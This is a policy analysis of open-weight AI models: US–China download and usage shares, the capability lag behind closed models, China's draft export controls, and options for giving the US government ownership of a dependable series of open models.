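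Hugging Face supplied historical download figures up to July 2025, and the researchers collected the totals daily after that. They counted a new model as a derivative if its creator had labelled one of the 1,500 models as its starting point and it had more than five downloads. For inference, or running models, they used figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. OpenRouter reported how much text each month's ten busiest open models had processed.

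| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, Chinese models | 97 million by March 2025 | 1.15 billion by March 2026 |
| Total downloads, American models | 177 million by March 2025 | 723 million by March 2026 |
| Chinese share of new derivatives | 10% in November 2023 | 70% in February 2026 |
| Qwen's share of new derivatives | 1% in January 2024 | 69% in February 2026 |
| Meta's share of new derivatives | 44% in August 2024 | 11% in February 2026 |
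| Chinese share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic | 2.8% in late 2024 | 72.7% in January 2026 |

Downloads of American models quadrupled in a year, but downloads of Chinese models grew almost twelvefold and passed the American total in late July 2025.

Almost all of China's share of new derivatives belongs to Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The 69% may overstate its usual share, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share of new derivatives at 40% or more between May 2025 and March 2026. Even at 40%, a policy change at Alibaba would affect more of the world's open-model development than one at any American company.

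### What downloads miss

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the total, and an automated test that downloads the same model every night adds 365 a year. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and also say that many people get models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. They give the overall total as 2.04 billion in one place and more than 3 billion in another, so their figures are more reliable for trends than for totals.

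Total downloads are a poor measure of who supplies the strongest open models, because about three quarters of them are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which take little compute to run and are common in automated tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded as many times as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

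OpenRouter's figures are better evidence of use, but they cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines might appear as one download and no traffic. None of the three measures records where users live, so they can't show how much Americans depend on Chinese models.

They also can't show whether people chose a Chinese model because they preferred it or because no American one met their needs. Another of the study's measures helps a little. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age, so a score of 1 means the model has just reached the top ten for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 six months after its release and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super about 11 after two months, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout.

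That success partly reflects how few developers publish models of between 100 and 250 billion parameters, but it also suggests that users will adopt a good American model when one is available. Users also switch quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic within about a month of its release in December 2025. An American developer with a strong model would not have to wait years for Qwen's users to switch.

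### How far open models trail the best closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It grew to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

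Mozilla reached a similar answer with a different method. It used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When closed models can complete 12-hour tasks, open models can complete tasks of about seven hours.

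In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones at hacking, and several American commentators have since quoted the estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. The main one is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

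Two further estimates are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests that anyone can download, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
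|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

Some of the spread is real, because open models are closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 matched or beat closed models at building web pages but was well behind them at professional office work. But public and private tests probably give different results because developers can tune a model to a test they can see, and Epoch AI thinks open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones.

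The methods also measure the lag at different times. The British institute compares release dates, while Epoch AI measures the gap every day. Suppose an open model matches a closed one released four months earlier, and no better open model appears for another three months. The lag is four months by release dates. Measured daily, it grows from four months to seven and averages 5.5. Users' experience is closer to the daily figure, which is one reason it matters how regularly new open models arrive.

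All these estimates may be too low, since leading companies have unreleased closed models. Closed models can also be much better than open ones even when the lag is only a few months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, though it cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The lag could still be a few months if the best closed models improved a lot in that time.

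The larger problem for an American policymaker is that these figures describe the world's best open models, which are Chinese, and American open models are further behind. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and it scored 141 on Epoch AI's index. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scored 146. Two days after publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. The margins of error are wide, but the best estimate places gpt-oss-120b level with o3-mini, a closed model OpenAI had released in January.

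### The American record, 2023 to 2026

The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI's data and from Lambert and Brand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Meta publishes Llama 2 |
| April and July 2024 | Meta publishes Llama 3, then Llama 3.1 |
| April 2025 | Meta publishes Llama 4 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open language model since 2019 |
| October 2025 | Reflection AI, a start-up, raises $2 billion to build open models near the frontier |
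| December 2025 | Nvidia publishes Nemotron 3 Nano |
| January 2026 | Arcee, a small company that also works for the Energy Department, publishes Trinity Large |
| By March 2026 | Nvidia publishes Nemotron 3 Super |
| April 2026 | Google publishes Gemma 4; Meta releases Muse Spark as a closed model |
| July 2026 | Thinking Machines publishes Inkling |
| By September 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer |
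| November to December 2026 | Amazon announces Ergo, Nvidia Nemotron 4 Super and Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small |

Meta was the main American supplier of open models for two years. Llama 3.1 raised its share of new derivatives to a peak in the second half of 2024, but Llama 4 did much worse. Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, where zero means that no Meta model was in the monthly top ten. A year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark without releasing its weights.

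Meta's return to open weights began modestly with Muse Glimmer. Hedlin links to Meta's announcement of it as an example of an open model that can run on a personal device. Meta had also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would be a much bigger step.

Newer American suppliers started with far fewer downloads than Qwen. From August 2025 to March 2026, Nvidia had 30.7 million downloads, the research institute Ai2 had 14.8 million and IBM had 8.6 million, according to Lambert and Brand. They compare the newer American developers' combined total, about 56 million, with Qwen's 942 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Qwen's total goes back to 2023 and the American total covers about eight months. But Qwen had 154 million downloads in February 2026 alone.

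Google has released open models more regularly than any other American developer. It published Gemma 2 in mid-2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Gemma has consistently been the base for about a tenth of new derivative models. But Gemma models are small. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 is about a ninetieth the size of Kimi K3.

### Do the recent releases show that developers can be relied on?

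American companies kept publishing useful open models after Meta paused, contrary to the most pessimistic prediction of 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss four months after Llama 4, and at least five American developers published open models in the following year. A user who would accept any American open model never had to wait long for one.

A user who had built on Llama was worse off, because Meta took more than a year to publish another open language model. OpenAI had earlier gone six years between open language models. Having many suppliers shortens the wait for the next model, but it doesn't make any one model family dependable. Someone who has fine-tuned a model and gotten it approved for use with patients can't switch as easily as an OpenRouter customer can.

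Meta's choices in 2026 also fit the prediction that companies give away their weaker models and sell their stronger ones. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, within about a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Meta kept it closed. Meta then published a model that could run on a personal device. These are only two models, and it would count against the prediction if Meta published a strong version of Muse Spark. It would also count against it if any developer announced a release date well in advance and, on that date, published a model it could have sold at a high price.

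For now, developers have met the licence condition in its weak sense and have given the country several domestic sources of open models. They have not provided a reliable series of models near the frontier. The best open models are much closer to it, but their developers are subject to another government.

### Relying on China's choices

The Chinese government could end the supply of open models from China because, as Webster notes, it can use legal or other means to stop companies from publishing weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that in early July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as forbidding public release. About a week later, Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source.

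In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) suggest that China's government is settling on a compromise in which companies could release basic models freely, officials would review the security of frontier models, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. They say Beijing has supported open weights so far because open models help offset a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chip makers a target to design for. The first reason would weaken if China got enough chips.

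On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not using Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. China also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and in the meantime exporters must register certain transfers.

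The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out which models would be restricted. A model qualifies if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under it but ranks in the top ten. The published versions of all three stay exempt, but Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 gets no exemption. A separate ban would apply to models trained on what the state classes as core data. The state newspaper Global Times stresses in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that restricted technologies, unlike banned ones, could still leave the country with permission.

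The exemption protects models that people can already download, so it would not cover a new model before its release. A successor to Kimi K3 would probably exceed the size limit as soon as Moonshot finished training it. The draft might then require Moonshot to get a licence before posting the weights where foreigners can download them. It offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases would need a licence. If so, China would have something like the public check that America chose not to apply to open models in its August framework. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. "Potential" seems right, since officials could grant every licence or almost none.

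Chinese regulators have already shown that they will stop a transfer they dislike. In April 2026 they blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, and by August the deal had fallen through. That case concerned the sale of a company, so it is stronger evidence of Beijing's willingness to intervene than of its view of open weights.

Other countries have the same worry about Washington. According to Lawfare, several suppliers advertised their independence soon after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. Japan's Sakana offered a model "without the risk of export controls", and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. The city can keep and alter that version of Qwen indefinitely, but it still depends on Alibaba, and on Beijing, for a better base model.

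American users of Chinese models are in Rio's position. If China stopped releasing new models, a model that was four months behind the frontier would be sixteen months behind a year later, and its users would have to move to whatever American developers had decided to publish by then.

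## Who could be the owner: an agency, a research centre, or private labs under contract

The government could give those users something better to move to by putting someone in charge of producing American open models, or by paying or persuading companies to publish theirs. The Energy Department is already building an open model with a private company, and the National Science Foundation is helping a nonprofit build several. People outside government have proposed three more designs: a new research centre at the Commerce Department, a legal bargain with the closed laboratories, and a large payment to any developer that delivers a good enough model.

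Each design must specify who decides on release, who trains the model, who pays, who answers to whom, and what happens if no model is ready by the deadline. The last of these is the clearest test of whether a design creates an owner, because only an owner has failed at its job if no model appears.

### The Energy Department's open-model programme

The Genesis Mission is a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and its goal is to make American research twice as productive and influential within ten years. The Energy Department leads the work through its 17 national laboratories, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it.

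In July 2026 the Department of Energy and the start-up Arcee announced Genesis-Science-1, an open model for scientists. On 7 August the department launched a wider Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for fields such as fusion, materials and biology (Department of Energy, 2026). According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing power and will train the model, build the software around it and prepare it for release. Arcee AI said in a second announcement that scientists at the national laboratories will supply reviewed scientific material.

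This is a sensible division of work. Arcee can pay engineers market salaries, which a federal department cannot, and the laboratories have data and expertise that no start-up could buy. The division also leaves a private company doing most of what an owner would do.

The department has published detailed rules for people who want to contribute. Universities, companies and laboratories can offer scientific text and code for the early stages of training, or worked examples, software and tests for the later ones. Applicants describe the scientific work and why it matters, what material is ready, which experts can support it and how others may use it. The Department of Energy then runs each application through five gates:

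1. scientific fit;
2. rights and handling;
3. expert and evaluation readiness;
4. technical integration;
5. final programme selection.

Successful contributors get early access to the model so that they can evaluate it, and credit in the technical report.

The deadlines are tight. Applications to supply early training data closed on 14 August, and the chosen contributors had to deliver by 28 August. For later-stage material, applications closed on 25 August and delivery was due by 14 September. The department expects a new round every three months. Arcee originally gave 6 August as the first deadline, so the department seems to have extended it by eight days.

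These gates and dates concern what goes into the model. The gates don't test the finished model for misuse, and the dates bind contributors, not the department. Neither the launch announcement nor the programme's website names an official who decides whether to publish the weights or sets a deadline for the decision. The announcement invites participants to help shape the models' "governance", which suggests the department had not settled the matter by August. 0dev's *Arcee AI and US DOE Announce Genesis-Science-1, a 1T Open-Weight Model*, a summary on a small website, gives the release date only as "later this year".

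The gap would matter most if the model proved dangerous. The department wants its open models to help with biology, the field where Amodei most fears misuse. If late tests showed that Genesis-Science-1 could help make a pathogen, someone would have to choose between publishing it, withholding it and retraining it without some of the data. Gil is the obvious person to decide, but Arcee will presumably hold the finished weights and would gain from a prompt launch, while the laboratories' biologists would understand the danger better than either of them. In the Department of Energy's longer announcement, Gil described the model as "answerable to the scientists who do" the national laboratories' work. That may fairly describe a tool researchers can inspect, but it doesn't establish who answers to Congress.

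The programme's legal basis is also thin. An executive order can tell a department how to use the powers and money it already has, but a later president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Congress controls the money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* attributes the funding for other Genesis awards to the 2025 tax and spending law, which the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut, and to the department's other appropriations. Those awards pay for a shared scientific computing service and a consortium that builds AI models for science, but they don't guarantee money for a successor to Genesis-Science-1.

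A department with many duties may also struggle to protect one of them. In November 2026 Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Even if the reports are wrong, physicists who lose a grant in a year when the department trains a large model will suspect a connection, and they have allies in Congress. A body that only released models would avoid this conflict but would be easier to abolish.

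The Department of Energy could fix much of this without waiting for a new institution. It already has a template for Genesis funding awards, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*. An "other transaction" (OT) agreement falls outside many of the usual federal contracting rules, so the two sides have more freedom to negotiate terms. An agreement like this for an open model could name the official who decides on release, set a date, and require the developer to hand over the weights if it went bankrupt or another company bought it.

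The department also doesn't have to rely on Arcee alone. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, another open-model start-up, would provide models to the national laboratories. If one company fell behind, an official with a duty to deliver could turn to the other.

### A research centre with a long contract

The government could instead give the job to a federally funded research and development centre. A university, nonprofit or company runs such a centre under a long-term agreement with a federal agency, which pays for most of its work. For example, the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. After the National Academies recommended in 2011 that NASA begin bringing samples back from Mars, NASA decided to launch a new rover and had the laboratory build and operate it.

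A panel of experts consulted by the Institute for Defense Analyses thought the best sponsors "set only 'the what'" and let the laboratory work out how. That would suit open models well. The sponsoring agency could set the release date and the required level of capability, and leave the data, model size and training method to the engineers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes such a centre at the Commerce Department. Its strongest argument is that a centre can pay enough to recruit from the same pool as industry, because its staff are not civil servants. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the limit or more. The federation also argues that many senior researchers would accept less money for the freedom to publish, since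 some already leave companies for universities for much lower salaries. This partly answers Dylan Patel's point that open models lack talent rather than money. The argument about publishing may apply even better to an owner of open models, whose staff could publish nearly everything they did.

The proposed laboratory's remit does not include releasing weights. It would study how to measure AI systems, develop standards, look for security risks, and advise on which models or chips might need export controls. It might train small models as experiments. The federation notes that building industry-scale models from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a laboratory can avoid this expense by evaluating models that others have trained.

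The proposed budgets reflect that choice. A small version with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. If a leading model costs several hundred million dollars, a single one would use up the full laboratory's entire budget, including salaries, for two or three years.

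The laboratory would therefore be better suited to testing the models than to owning them. Giving it both jobs would also recreate the weakness in OpenAI's review of gpt-oss, where the organisation that wanted to publish a model judged whether it was safe.

A research centre that trained and released models would take a long time to set up. The agency must show that existing sources cannot meet its need and that the government has enough experts to judge the centre's work. It must keep funding reasonably steady and choose an operator without conflicts of interest. It must also publish at least three notices over 90 days and submit the plan to the White House's procurement office. Commerce gave notice of its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, in September 2014. If Commerce gave notice of a new centre in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the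 centre would open in about June 2028 and only then begin work on its first model.

Opponents could also use the test about existing sources to stop the project. They would point out that several American companies publish open models and that the Energy Department is building one. Supporters would have to reply that none of these provides a dependable series near the frontier. That is true so far, but it would become harder to argue each time a good open model came out.

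Using an existing centre would avoid most of the delay. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, two of the Energy Department's national laboratories, are federally funded research centres with large AI programmes. The department could amend one laboratory's agreement to require it to release open models. The federation reports complaints that such centres drift beyond their original missions and that the department manages its laboratories too closely. These problems seem worth accepting to save a year and a half, since the best open models trail closed ones by only months.

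An agreement with a research centre can last up to five years and is renewable, which makes it more stable than an executive order, although Congress can still cut the budget. The sponsoring agency can also penalise failure by refusing to renew the agreement or by choosing another operator. Homeland Security opened its first centre in 2004, announced plans for a successor in 2008 and selected the nonprofit MITRE to run it in 2009. These penalties can take years to apply, since a centre that missed a release in its first year might keep its contract for another four.

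### A grant to a nonprofit

Ai2, a Seattle research institute founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, already builds and publishes open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded it $75 million, and Nvidia added $77 million. Ai2 (2025) said the money would support an open AI system for scientific research, with Ai2's Noah Smith leading the work and researchers at four universities taking part.

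A government would have less persuading to do if it gave Ai2 a grant than if it made any arrangement with a company. Ai2 has no closed model to protect, so it loses little by publishing, and publishing advances its mission. Along with the weights, it releases the data, code and evaluations that other researchers need to study its models or retrain them from scratch, as the ATOM Project wanted.

But the award is small for the task. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than Ai2 would have even if it spent all $152 million on one model, and it also has to pay for hardware and research. The foundation could give more, but its whole budget was $9.06 billion in 2024, and nearly 2,000 colleges, universities and institutions depend on it. A $1 billion grant for one model would have taken 11% of that budget, so Congress would probably have to provide new money.

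Nvidia supplies slightly more than half of the award. That is generous, but it makes a national project depend on a company that may, as Lambert predicts, cut much of its funding for open models.

Ai2 promised "leading open multimodal models" (models that handle images and other media as well as text), but its announcement contains no release dates and no standard for "leading". If Ai2 delivered a year late, the foundation might hold back later payments or reject its next application. But the foundation could reasonably decide that Ai2 had produced useful research anyway.

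A contract with deadlines could make Ai2 a supplier to an owner assigned by government. Ai2 might not want such a contract, because researchers value being able to change direction when an idea fails, and deadlines would take away some of that freedom.

### A bargain with the closed laboratories

The best American models belong to companies that mostly keep them closed. The Manhattan Institute's plan, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would give those companies the antitrust protection they want through a safe harbour, which shields them from liability when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release capable open models on a schedule, once the models had passed an independent risk evaluation.

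Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that exchange information about attackers may worry about being sued. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to stop the law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this kind. Companies have some reason to worry, since a September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

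The bargain would draw on the companies that employ most of the best researchers, and the government would not have to pay for training. It might also make American models cheaper to use, because any company with servers can run a published model, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Gupta and colleagues attribute the success of Chinese models largely to price.

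Whether a laboratory would accept depends on how much it values the safe harbour. In the earlier timing example, publishing a model at once cost its developer $120 million. A laboratory that valued the safe harbour at $150 million would therefore accept. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection. If these already gave the laboratory $60 million of that value, the new law would add only $90 million, and the laboratory would decline.

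Congress could make the offer more attractive by protecting more kinds of cooperation, but that could harm the public. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Safety may justify a slowdown, but such a broad exemption could also let the leading companies compete less with one another. The safe harbour in the Manhattan Institute's plan covers cooperation on safety and on preventing theft and distillation, which is easier to defend but probably less attractive to the companies.

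The government also loses its bargaining power if Congress grants AI companies an antitrust exemption without a duty to publish, because the companies would then have no reason to accept that duty later. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

How much the public gained would then depend on the terms of the promise. A company that promised to publish a "capable" version of its model might choose an old or small one, as OpenAI did when it published gpt-oss and kept GPT-5 closed. A yearly release of something as good as the previous year's best closed model would be far more valuable than a monthly release of models for phones. A reluctant company could also submit a model that it expected to fail the risk evaluation, then use the failure to justify not publishing.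 To prevent this, the law would have to require the company to offer a safer model within a fixed time.

Officials might hesitate to take away the safe harbour, the obvious penalty for a missed release, because the companies would stop sharing information about attacks and their customers would be less safe. A fine would be easier to impose without harming anyone else, and it could rise with each month of delay.

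Congress could also require releases instead of bargaining for them. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes this for small models that would resemble the companies' large ones. It argues that concern about innovation blocked earlier safety measures, such as California's SB 1047, and that its own rule would help both safety and innovation. No company could decline, but one might demand compensation for its property or claim that the order compels speech. Small models would also be more useful to researchers than to a business that needs a model close to the frontier.

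### A buyer that pays on delivery

Some open-model developers struggle to raise money because investors doubt that free weights will be profitable. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay a set sum to American developers whose open models meet objective criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, so taxpayers would lose nothing if a training run failed. It would take no shares in the companies, because an official whose department owned part of one developer might favour it over the others. Hedlin thinks the total has to be in the tens of billions of dollars.

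The promise can attract investment before the government spends anything. If training a model costs $1.5 billion and the payment is $4 billion, investors should expect to profit as long as they think the chance of success is above 37.5%. At $4 billion per model, a $20 billion commitment would cover five models and be more than 130 times the size of the Ai2 award.

Investors must also believe that the government will pay. If they see a one-in-four chance that Congress will cancel the scheme before the model is ready, the expected payment falls to $3 billion and the chance of success they require rises to 50%. Congress could reassure them by setting aside the whole sum at the start, but legislators may dislike committing $20 billion to models that nobody has built yet.

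The criteria would be hard to write. The government would need private tests, because developers can tune a model to public ones, and would have to check that the model stayed safe after attackers tried to remove its safeguards. It would also have to decide whether the standard should change over time. Under a fixed standard set in 2027, a model that qualified in 2029 might win the money despite being obsolete. If the standard rose with the best closed models, developers would be betting on how fast their richer competitors improved.

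The developer would still decide whether to publish. Officials could refuse to pay for a model they judged unsafe, but the developer could release it anyway unless the country also had a public check on releases. A closed company could also ignore the offer if it earned more by keeping its model's weights private.

The payment would also end on delivery, so a hospital that adapted its software to the winning model would have no assurance of a successor unless the government had promised to buy a series. Hedlin's second proposal might help by having the federal agencies that benefit most from running and adapting their own models prefer secure, capable American open models to closed ones, which could give developers a reason to keep improving them. Under the third proposal, closed companies would sell distillation rights, letting American open developers train on the outputs of the best closed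 models. This would give open developers a cheaper, lawful route towards the frontier and bring the closed companies some income.

If no model qualified by the deadline, the government would keep its money. That protects taxpayers better than a grant does, but nobody would be responsible for offering a higher price or looking for another supplier.

### Which designs create an owner

The table shows each design as it stands, with the research centre as the Federation of American Scientists proposed it.

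| Design | Who decides on release | Who trains | Who pays | Who answers to whom | If a date is missed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Open Models | Nobody named | Arcee, for the first model | Arcee secured the computing power; laboratories supply data and expertise | Arcee works with the department, which answers to the president and Congress | No release date announced, so no clear consequence | No named decision-maker |
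| Research centre at Commerce | Outside its remit | The centre, but only small experimental models | Congress, through Commerce | The centre answers to Commerce | Commerce could replace the operator | Slow to set up; proposed for testing, not releasing |
| Grant to Ai2 | Ai2 | Ai2 and its university partners | National Science Foundation and Nvidia | Ai2 answers to its funders for the project | Funders could refuse another grant | Too little money for a frontier model |
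| Antitrust bargain | The laboratory, after an independent evaluation | The laboratory | The laboratory, in return for legal protection | The laboratory answers to whoever enforces the bargain | It could lose the protection | Laboratories can decline |
| Advance market commitment | The developer | The developer | The government, on delivery | The developer answers to its investors | The government pays nothing | Nobody must find another supplier |

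None of the five designs creates an owner yet. The grant to Ai2, the antitrust bargain and the advance market commitment leave the release decision with developers but change their reasons for publishing. A research centre could become an owner if Congress gave it a different mission and several times the proposed budget. Genesis Open Models comes closest to creating an owner, because a public body has announced it will produce open-weight models and has a senior official in charge of the wider mission.

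The designs also work better together. An owner could obtain models through contracts, grants and advance purchases. Suppose Congress told the Energy Department to deliver a general-purpose open model every year. The department could pay Arcee to train one, promise a payment to any other developer that produced a better one first, and ask a separate research centre to test whichever model won. If Arcee failed and nobody claimed the payment, the department would still have to find another way to deliver a model, while a buyer without that duty could give up.

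The Energy Department is probably the most practical choice for an owner, mainly because it has laboratories, computers and a project under way. But its programme is for science, and serving hospitals, banks and software companies would be well outside its usual work. Commerce knows those users better but has much less experience of building large machines. Congress would have to choose between them and put the duty in a statute. For now, if Genesis-Science-1 fails to appear, a committee could ask Gil why, but he could reply that his department's launch announcement set no date for it.

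## Could an assigned owner keep near the frontier?

If Congress set an annual release deadline and the Energy Department met it with models two years out of date, few people would download them. An owner's authority over releases matters only if its models are good enough to use. That depends on chips, staff, data and perhaps a right to learn from closed models.

### Computing power

The ATOM Project called for at least one American laboratory to have more than 10,000 leading chips. Interconnects explains that a developer needs chips for the main training run and, at the same time, for experiments to improve the next design. The price of a single run can therefore be a misleading guide to the cost of developing a model, as the ATOM Project says of the $5 million often quoted for DeepSeek V3.

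South Korea's government is running a contest to build a national open model, which gives a recent price for such chips. Each remaining team gets about 1,000 of them. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, reports an official estimate that renting them for six months costs 40 billion won per team, or about $30 million. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cost about $590 million a year, more than four times the budget of the full research centre proposed for Commerce.

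A respectable model can cost far less. Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people, trained its Motif 3 model with access to just 768 Nvidia chips. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the computing cost at about $15 million, including experiments. Motif 3 beat Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Arcee AI, the Energy Department's partner, trained four models for $20 million, according to a Fortune headline quoted on the company's *Building Open Intelligence*.

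But Motif 3, built with about $15 million, scored 47 on the index in August 2026, about three quarters of the best closed model's 63. Nobody has shown that another $15 million would close the gap. The leading companies work on a much larger scale. According to Kan and colleagues, even Thinking Machines, which is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, has a deal with Nvidia for more than a gigawatt of computing power, whereas Motif's chips draw less than two megawatts. The ATOM Project's 10,000 chips would therefore put an owner well ahead of Motif but far behind the richest developers.

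Governments can also buy chips and fail to use them. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that only 51.8% of the 10,104 chips the government had allocated across 215 projects were in use in September 2026. The nearly 4,900 idle chips would have made up almost half the cluster the ATOM Project asked for. This supports the ATOM Project's warning against dividing resources among many small efforts.

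### Staff

Leading models usually come from teams of fifty to a few hundred people, according to Interconnects. A federal agency would struggle to hire such people under the government's pay cap. The Federation of American Scientists points out that some top researchers also own shares in private AI companies, which complicates taking a government job even for someone willing to accept the pay cut.

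Matching industry pay for most of the team would cost little compared with renting chips. Suppose government pay is capped at $200,000 and an owner needs 80 new PhDs at twice the cap and 20 senior researchers at five times the cap. They would cost $52 million a year, compared with $20 million if everyone earned the cap. The extra $32 million is about 5% of the rent on 10,000 chips. A few famous researchers would cost far more, but for most of the team the obstacle is the pay rules rather than the budget. A contractor or a federally funded research centre can avoid those rules.

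Money alone may not attract the right people, though. South Korea offered each team in its first round about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, and Kan and colleagues report that only the start-up Upstage accepted. Patel, one of the three, had earlier said that open models were held back by a lack of talent rather than money. Motif fits his view, since its small team outscored LG and SK Telecom. Its success also suggests a public owner could do well with a few dozen excellent people, if it could keep them once larger companies tried to hire them.

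### Data

A government has its clearest advantage in data. It holds records and research results that private companies can't easily get, and it can buy a licence once for several developers. South Korea spent about $45 million on data in its first round, mostly on books, news articles and video broadcasts. All the teams shared this data, along with some government records. The country's next programme sets aside 800 billion won (about $590 million) for training data.

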